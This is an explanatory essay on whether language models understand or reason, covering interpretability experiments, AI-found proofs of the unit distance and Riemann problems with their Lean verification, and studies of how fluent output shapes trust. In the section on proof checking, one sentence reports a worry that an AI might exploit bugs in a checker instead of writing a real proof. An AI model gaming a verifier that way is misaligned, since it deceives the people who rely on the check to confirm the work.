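Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on examples of the forces themselves, then looked for a formula that matched its new predictions. A few examples should have been enough if it had already learned Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. Each of five samples of solar systems led to a different, nonsensical formula, and three of the formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

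They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network that only has to predict legal moves gains little by distinguishing between such boards.

This test measures how a network adapts to a new task, not what its activations contain, so it doesn't contradict the Othello interventions. But it shows that a network can predict well, even on new cases, using something that doesn't transfer to a closely related problem.

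Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way Vafa's team had designed the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training it had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. It never learned an accurate map, so it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as ordinary numbers and added small errors to the training data so that the network would learn to handle errors in its own predictions.

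What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With a long record of positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had done, and continued the curve. With only the most recent positions, it represented the force on the planet. This is possible because, for a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

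The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Earlier positions aren't needed.

So transformers can learn a Newtonian method. However, the researchers had to limit the information available to the network, and they knew which limit would help because they already knew the physics. The Keplerian network also shows that a model can learn something other than Newton's law without relying on shallow tricks, since an ellipse describes the real structure of an orbit even though it doesn't explain why the planet follows it.

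### A logical rule that knowledge can override

A language model may have a general method for solving a problem without relying on it consistently. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of language models that complete syllogisms. An invented example is "All morps are drans. All drans are quobbles. So all morps are …" On their account, the model first tends to repeat "drans" from the first premise. Other parts then suppress "drans", the word the two premises share, so that "quobbles" can become the answer. The same mechanism was also necessary for syllogisms about familiar things.

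A method can work the same way for any content without being logically valid. If the premises were "All morps are drans" and "All quobbles are drans", it wouldn't follow that morps are quobbles or that they aren't, but a model that only suppressed the shared word might still answer "quobbles". To show that a model follows a logical rule, researchers would also have to check that it doesn't apply the rule where it shouldn't.

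Millière and Buckner also report that, in this research, knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override the general mechanism, particularly when the logical conclusion conflicts with what is true. This bears on the finding that models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. For syllogisms, some models seem to have a general method, but it competes with their knowledge of the world, so such errors don't necessarily mean that a model lacks one.

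### Do the results apply to larger models?

The clearest results come from the smallest networks. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights and the network that followed assignments has about 38 million, and each learned only one task from data the researchers had designed. These results show what a transformer can learn, but a commercial model may not have learned the same things. The small networks' weaknesses may not carry over to commercial models either. The 2024 report on Othello-GPT suggests that the network may be too large for its task, which would leave it room to memorise rules that a model with more to learn couldn't fit.

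Some findings reappear in larger models. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families uses internal labels to connect things with their properties. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may represent ideas more generally.

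There is less evidence about the newest models. The 2026 experiment with rows of dots included an intervention on DeepSeek V3, but the results were mixed. The makers of the leading commercial models don't release their weights, so outsiders can't run these tests on those models. Reasoning models are also harder to study, because tracing how a model produces one token explains only a tiny part of a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, and the model may carry an important result from one token to another through the text.

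### Can a patchwork of rules amount to reasoning?

The rules in a "bag of heuristics" vary, although the phrase makes a model sound as if it is only guessing. The assignment network uses a shortcut when it answers from the first line, because it ignores the chain. But the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 always holds, and people memorise it too.

A patchwork of rules inside a transformer may still be an algorithm. In the online discussion of the Othello report, one reader pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out many small checks. The program's loops make it obvious that these checks follow a system, but if a network did them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Working out the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can hardly avoid doing many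 checks at once. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If so, the list might be an algorithm in a different form.

Under the more lenient standards, rules of thumb can count as reasoning if they reflect a problem's structure and work on new cases. Claude's method of addition partly meets this condition. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so 100 stored facts are enough to find the last digit of any sum, however long the numbers are. The estimate of size is more limited. For 36 + 59, an estimate within five of the right answer was enough to settle on 95. For 3,648 + 5,937, an estimate of 9,600, give or take 50, would leave ten possible answers ending in 5, from 9,555 to 9,645. A model with only these two paths would tend to get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong. A pupil who carried the 1 could reach 9,585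 without learning any new rules.

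## What do AI proofs of open problems show about understanding?

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before. High exam scores often raise the doubt that a system copied its answers from its training text, but it can't have copied a new proof. A new proof still doesn't show whether the system understood the mathematics, and some AI proofs are so long that few people understand them. Two results illustrate this, one with a proof short enough for specialists to read and the other with a proof that was 17 million lines long when it appeared.

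### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit gaps gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

Erdős saw that a grid also contains longer distances that many pairs share. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of these lie along the same row or column. The other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6n pairs, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all of them one unit apart. A distance of √1,105 gives even more pairs, about 16n, because most points in a large enough grid have 32 others at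 that distance.

With a good choice of distance for each size of grid, the number of pairs, as OpenAI gives it, is about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but δ stays the same however large n becomes, which contradicts the conjecture. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

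### From the grid to larger number systems

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, explained the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They describe the proof as generalising Erdős's grid.

A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes are no longer prime among them. For example, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying two of these factors together gives three numbers at a distance of 5 from zero:

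- (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i
- (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5
- (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i

Rotating each of them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives all 12 points in the grid example. Using more primes that split gives more points at the same distance, so Erdős used more of them as the grid grew.

The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. If a prime splits into f pairs of factors, choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, which is more than a million when f is 20. Many of these combinations produce numbers whose distance from zero is exactly one.

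Larger systems also have disadvantages, because their points can be more thinly spread and some combinations of factors don't correspond to any single number. The proof therefore needs systems in which the resulting losses grow more slowly than the number of combinations. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to construct such systems using infinite class field towers. The points of such a system lie in a space of many dimensions, so the last step is to map them onto the plane.

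Most of the ideas in the proof were already in the literature. Other researchers had used these towers to design codes and pack spheres, but those problems already involve many dimensions. Letting the number system grow without limit to answer a question about the plane was new. If the model found the proof by approximate retrieval, it must have retrieved several ideas and combined them in a way that nobody had tried on this problem.

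### Why the experts had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction:

- spend a lot of time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said that he believed it;
- think it worth extending the grid to other number systems;
- know enough about those systems to see that existing theory provides suitable ones.

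Sawin explains why even someone who met the first two conditions might have given up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to take more and more points from one larger number system, but the number of pairs then grows at the same rate as in Erdős's grid, whichever system is used. Someone who did this calculation would see no sign that the choice of system matters, and so no reason to try a sequence of systems.

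Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems that varied but stayed below a certain size. He had also thought of letting them grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

Both were using sensible expert heuristics. A mathematician has time for only a few approaches, so it usually makes sense to trust a conjecture that has survived for decades and to drop a method when the first calculation shows no gain. Here, both heuristics failed. Research on expertise suggests that intuition is reliable only when people get good feedback, and mathematicians get little feedback on the ideas they reject, because they don't find out whether an approach they never tried would have worked.

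Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same group could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, if someone had brought them together to look for one. On this view, the experts were able to carry out the proof but had no reason to look in the right place.

The model may have looked there because it had better judgement than the experts, or because it could be less selective. Bloom emphasises its patience and wide technical knowledge. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, most of which was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Shankar credits it with some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions, and concludes that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

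A chain of thought isn't always a faithful record of a model's reasoning, but Shankar's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. The switch from fixing the number system to fixing the primes is in the proof itself, and it was the idea that experts had lacked or dropped. The model also couldn't have tried every construction, because there are far too many.

The model's general judgement is harder to assess. Daniel Litt notes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A model that often tries ideas that are unlikely to work will sometimes find one that does, even if its choices are usually poor.

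### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who studies automatic theorem proving, first heard about the result in a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, which he found "a big relief".

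Either a proof or a counterexample would have settled the problem. Gowers thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this happened.

To make the comparison more precise, Gowers describes a measure of difficulty that his group at Cambridge has discussed. It is based on how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the hints can be written as k binary digits, or bits, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

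2^k + t

for the best choice of hints. The first term is there because an expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible ones.

Suppose an expert would need 10,000 hours with no hints, 500 hours with 10 bits of hints, and 5 hours with 20 bits. If trying out each possible hint takes an hour, the totals are 10,001, 1,524 and more than a million hours. The difficulty is the smallest total, 1,524 hours. A long hint makes the remaining work easy, but finding it without help would be very hard.

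For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that the hints might begin with "Look for a counterexample". He counts this hint as worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. In information theory, a message that someone thought had a 1 in 16 chance of being true carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A second hint would lead the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied a third: try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small.

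Gowers judges the total length of the hints to be fairly short, because most of the other steps were in the literature. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. This would make the hints look shorter than they were.

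The measure describes how hard a proof is for people to find, so it doesn't show how the model found it. But it makes the suspicion that AI is solving only certain kinds of problem more precise. Gowers thought AI might have an advantage on problems whose proofs need wide knowledge and persistence but few hints. He didn't expect this to reassure mathematicians for long, and bet that AI progress would continue.

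### Curves with many solutions

Some other AI results also extend a human construction, including one described in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 5² = 3³ − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), and repeating such steps gives infinitely many rational points. All the rational points on this curve come from (3, 5), so its rank, the number of independent starting points it needs, is 1.

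Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks have an upper limit remains an open question. A record requires only one curve, which a computer can check, but a proof that ranks have a limit would have to cover every elliptic curve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

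On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This made the distinction between finding an example and proving a general statement less reassuring. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected pattern. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average.

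A standard formula, written li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If π(x) is the true number, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for every x from 2,657 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159…. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The error is 130, and the hypothesis allows up to about 550. Computers had checked enormous numbers of cases, but no amount of checking could show that the claim never fails.

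A few months earlier, Claude had not been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the attempt had failed but produced a new partial result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what to the later proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

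One of Claude's contributions concerned a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If someone can build one with a fivefold root at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 20 solutions. But repeated roots involve derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X operations called theta lifts, each taking the place of a repeated root. For primes up to a million, that would be 1,000 operations. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

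If the account is accurate, the person supplied the first step of the proof, solving a simpler related problem, which is one of Polya's heuristics. Outsiders can check the finished proof but not which of the two had each idea, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. The ideas in the unit distance result are easier to attribute, because the model worked without human help once it had the problem.

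### What the computer checked

Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, without an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The four conditions in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) show what such a check involves:

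- Lean's official statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that official statement.
- Every step of the proof is valid.

The first and third conditions matter because a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. For example, nobody has proved by hand that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but if a file defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would take one line and Lean would accept it. For Alpöge's theorem, experts had examined the official statement long before, and two separate programs confirmed that the theorem matched it.

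The programs that check proofs can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found several in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had just created a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That checker accepted the Riemann proof, and so did others written by different people in different programming languages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

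These checks establish the Riemann hypothesis about as firmly as any theorem has ever been established, but they don't require anyone to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, said a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

A much easier theorem shows the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. You can prove this by adding them one at a time, or by noticing that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on make 50 pairs, each adding up to 101. The pairs also show why the result holds and how to find the sum for any other range. Buzzard was asking for this kind of explanation.

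### Was it brute force?

Some people think the proof came from searching on an enormous scale. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking further ahead than any person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so proving one means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. Zador argues that the search in mathematics has to be wide as well as deep, and that only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all those fields at once.

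Zador tested part of this idea by mapping five Lean proofs, two that AI had helped to find and three by people. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each step to one of them. The Riemann proof ranged most widely across fields. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and when one step used another, the two belonged to different fields 29 per cent of the time.

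Zador points out that he isn't a mathematician and that a program produced the map by analysing text and code. The program sorted the steps partly by file name, and did so more roughly for two of the five proofs, including the other AI proof. Five proofs are also too few to show that AI proofs in general range more widely, since a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have ranged more widely too.

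Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and gave the real length as about 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. If he is right, the extra material may have affected Zador's figures, and the 17 million lines are a poor measure of how much searching Claude did or how hard the theorem is.

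The comparison with Deep Blue leaves out what guided the search. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Suppose a proof had only 20 steps, with ten sensible options at each. At Deep Blue's speed, trying all 10²⁰ combinations would take about 16,000 years, and the Riemann proof has far more than 20 steps. Claude must therefore have discarded nearly all the possibilities without trying them. The length of the proof and the number of fields it covers don't show whether Claude did this using something like an expert's sense of what is promising.

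### Does a proof have to explain?

Some critics deny that the Lean code serves the purposes of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that, historically, people generally had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true before they could prove it, and others could then learn those ideas and build on them. Readers can also, in principle, check a proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true.

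De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians fall short of this ideal in practice. Published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and mathematicians routinely rely on results from other fields that they haven't checked. Someone who runs a checker on Alpöge's code has to trust the software, but doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. In that respect, the Lean proof is easier to check independently than many journal proofs.

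In November 2026 nobody could yet read the proof Alpöge had announced, but a rival attempt shows that a readable argument can also mislead. On the day of the announcement, other mathematicians released a 940-page manuscript in ordinary mathematical language, in which Alessandro Masullo had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the manuscript doesn't prove the hypothesis because the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to it.

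A proof can be useful even if it doesn't explain why the result is true. Yates notes that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis is true. With the proof, all of them now hold without that assumption.

De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger as a claim about what mathematicians value. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois developed a theory that explains which equations have such formulas. As *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Mathematicians already knew from Abel that the general formula doesn't exist, so they must have valued Galois's theory for more than that answer.

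*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proofs became important because they were the only practical way to check an intuition on a large scale. If software can do the checking, people can judge a proof more by its ideas. Bloom applied this standard to the unit distance result. Asked whether it had improved our understanding of geometry, he gave "a moderated yes", because it shows that number theory has far more to offer geometry than people had suspected. But he thought some geometers would be disappointed, since a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools.

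People's understanding of the Riemann proof also began to improve almost immediately. McBurnett lists what happened in the first ten days:

- A group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines and wrote a guide to reading it.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that AI models had written under his direction, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
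- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust.

Buzzard's remark was therefore about a particular moment, because people may later come to understand a proof that no one could understand when it appeared. But 300,000 lines are still too many for one person to hold in mind, and Zador thinks a theory feels understood only when it is small enough to hold in mind.

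### Tao on cleverness and digestion

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, wrote in December 2025 that true general intelligence was probably beyond current AI tools, but that they were acquiring "artificial general cleverness". By this he meant the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by somewhat improvised means, which might include random guesses, brute force, or tricks from the training data, with strict checks to filter out the failures. He compared the result to a magic trick, which is less impressive once the audience knows how it works. He suggested that cleverness and intelligence, which tend to go together in people, are separate in AI tools.

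Tao also thought the Riemann hypothesis would need more than this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes him saying in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. According to Zador, Tao said in October that AI still couldn't tackle the problem and that solving it would need something beyond current AI. He also mentioned 2050. Williams reports this as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof, and Zador reports it as a time when people and AI together might make further progress. Alpöge announced the proof about five weeks later.

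Few people expected it so soon. In a survey that Williams cites, skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. Some mathematicians had made bolder predictions. Tsimerman had predicted in July that AI would be better than people at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

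Tao's forecast was wrong about AI, but his view of what the problem needed may have been partly right. Zador reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell, but it does connect many fields. If some of those connections are new, AI can help find the kind of link that Tao thought was missing. Tao's idea of general cleverness sets no limit on what cleverness can achieve, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it, and solving even the hardest problem wouldn't show that an AI had anything more than cleverness.

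In his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) discussed what should happen after someone finds a proof. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* lists the stages he described: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, publishing it, and what he calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians find the "right proof rather than its first proof", which can then go into textbooks. Tao said that AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, but that the later stages still needed people.

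Tao argued that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, and that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which means explaining, reviewing and improving proofs. He also warned about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI companies have a financial interest in solving famous problems, and the number of solved problems could rise without people understanding more mathematics. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, recommends in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, that mathematicians rewrite AI arguments in their own words, because this makes it hard to publish something they haven't understood.

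### Did the model understand?

The truth of a theorem doesn't depend on whether anyone understands its proof. The Riemann hypothesis was true before Riemann proposed it, but people need a reason to believe it, and the Lean checks now provide one. What Claude or OpenAI's model understood is a separate question, and so is how much people have learned since.

Neither result would persuade the strictest philosophers that a model understands. Searle could say that the man in the Chinese room might produce the same proofs by following rules, and Boghossian could say that nobody holds a model responsible for its conclusions. On a more practical view, understanding a proof means being able to explain its main idea, recognise which steps are essential, shorten it, apply its method elsewhere, and do other things of this kind. Unlike the stricter views, this one allows a model's performance to count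 as evidence of understanding.

The model's proof on the unit distance problem was valid, but people found ways to improve it. The proof controlled how several primes split, and after reading it Sawin saw that controlling one was enough. Alon and colleagues call the argument "unnecessarily subtle". It also used a slightly more awkward kind of tower than necessary. Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. But first proofs by people are often untidy too, and finding the main idea is usually harder than improving the proof.

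By November, AI was doing more of the later work on the Riemann proof. Claude helped to shorten it, and models drafted the explanations. The company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension assumes three published theorems. People directed these projects, so the projects don't show that a model could have decided by itself what needed explaining. Tao had called AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. A writer who understands a proof should be able to tell which points are interesting.

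The Riemann hypothesis was by far the more famous problem, but its proof is harder to use as evidence about the model alone. A mathematician chose the starting point, and Lean could reject any step that didn't work, so the result shows what Claude, Alpöge and the checker could do together. OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof in a single attempt, and people then worked with another AI tool to improve the presentation. The model had to keep a long argument consistent without a checker to correct it, on a problem where experts' intuitions about which direction to take had been wrong. This is good evidence of a general ability to combine ideas and draw valid conclusions from them, which would count as reasoning under the more lenient standards, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew which of its ideas mattered.

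## How does taking fluent output for thought distort public and policy judgement?

Most people who use a language model can't examine its activations or follow a long proof, so they judge it mainly by what it writes. They judge other people in much the same way, and it usually works. Someone who explains a heart condition clearly and in the right terms has probably studied medicine, because it is hard to learn to talk like a doctor without learning much of what doctors know.

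An invented example shows why this habit can fail with models. Suppose half the people who answer medical questions on a website know the subject. Of those who do, 90 per cent can write a fluent explanation, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. The chance that a fluent explanation comes from someone who knows the subject is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose a model answers half the questions correctly but writes fluently 99 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Replacing both 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.99 gives a 0.5 probability that a fluent answer is right. That is the same as the model's overall accuracy, so fluency is no evidence of correctness. A reader who still treats it as evidence is applying a rule that a lifetime of talking to people has confirmed.

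Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the practice of judging thought by language back to Descartes, who believed the only reliable outward sign of thought was the apt use of words in endlessly varied circumstances. For centuries no machine came close to this, so people had little reason to doubt him. But they misapplied his test as soon as programs could hold even a crude conversation. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, credited it with understanding and sympathy.

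Freire and colleagues call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds, and suggest that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. They add that such impressions aren't always mistaken. Unlike a cloud, which never has a face, a model that writes a good explanation may have worked out the answer.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

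Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Participants in the United States saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation.

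On the exam questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions where the model had given its own answer a low probability, and the models got only about half of them right. Someone who reasonably expected a model to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

Another measure avoids this problem by checking how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would do this half the time. Participants did it about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, while the models' own probabilities, which participants couldn't see, ranked the right answer higher about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the models' explanations didn't convey much of it.

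In a second experiment, some explanations were long, some were short, and some only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They picked out the right answer 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statements. They also trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' confidence was closer to the truth.

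Better-judged confidence didn't help participants answer the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Following the model was therefore sensible for people who had nothing else to rely on. Knowing when to doubt the model is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

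All three models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. That raises the average quality of the answers people trust, but it doesn't by itself make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Which beliefs go with taking advice?

People also attribute mental states to language models. In a survey published by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in 2024, 67 per cent of US adults attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. That figure is easy to misread, as a later experiment with a similar scale shows. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). Anyone who chose 2 or more counted as attributing some consciousness, and 57 per cent did. But the median rating was only 6, so at least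 half of the participants thought consciousness very unlikely or had only slight doubts about ruling it out.

The drop from 67 to 57 per cent may not be a trend, because the later study also included another task. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The advice came from earlier participants, who had been right only 62 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time, and switching made them no more accurate on average.

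On another scale from 1 to 100, though, the participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning, planning and memory, but only 12 for capacities such as fear and happiness. This counts against the idea that fluent writing simply persuades people that a complete human mind produced it. Still, people can have a fair idea of what a chatbot is and be unable to tell which of its confidently worded answers are wrong.

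In one study, people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who rated it as more conscious did not. The study can't show that believing ChatGPT is intelligent caused people to take its advice, but it suggests that public debate may focus on the wrong belief. Someone who is certain that a chatbot feels nothing can still trust its answer about a drug dose too much.

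People who know the technology also see minds in it. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models in one US study, and in 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient. The same article reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong" make a system seem more conscious. Steyvers and colleagues recommend similar wording, so a chatbot that helps users doubt its answers may also seem more like a mind to them.

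### Imitating a judgement

Rating a news outlet's reliability normally requires judgement as well as knowledge. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), six models often matched experts' ratings, but the researchers suspect the models did so by associating words with ratings instead of weighing evidence. The researchers call the resulting danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when people accept a plausible answer in place of a verified one.

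In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), three models received the text of the home pages of 2,302 news sites and classed each site as reliable or unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites, on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it considered unreliable. They agreed with it less often on the sites it considered reliable, a third of which GPT-4o mini classed as unreliable.

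The researchers then gave the models only each site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with NewsGuard, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, down from 0.85 with the home page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, down from 0.79. The researchers had instructed the models to judge each site's content, but the models evidently relied on prior information about many of the sites, or on clues in their names.

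Relying on reputation can be reasonable, and people do it when they recognise a well-known newspaper's web address. But it can mislead when the outlet is new or a fake site has copied a trusted name. The models also called right-leaning sites unreliable more often than others, even when NewsGuard had rated them reliable. Anyone who used such a model to filter news would adopt this bias, however reasonable the model's stated reasons sounded.

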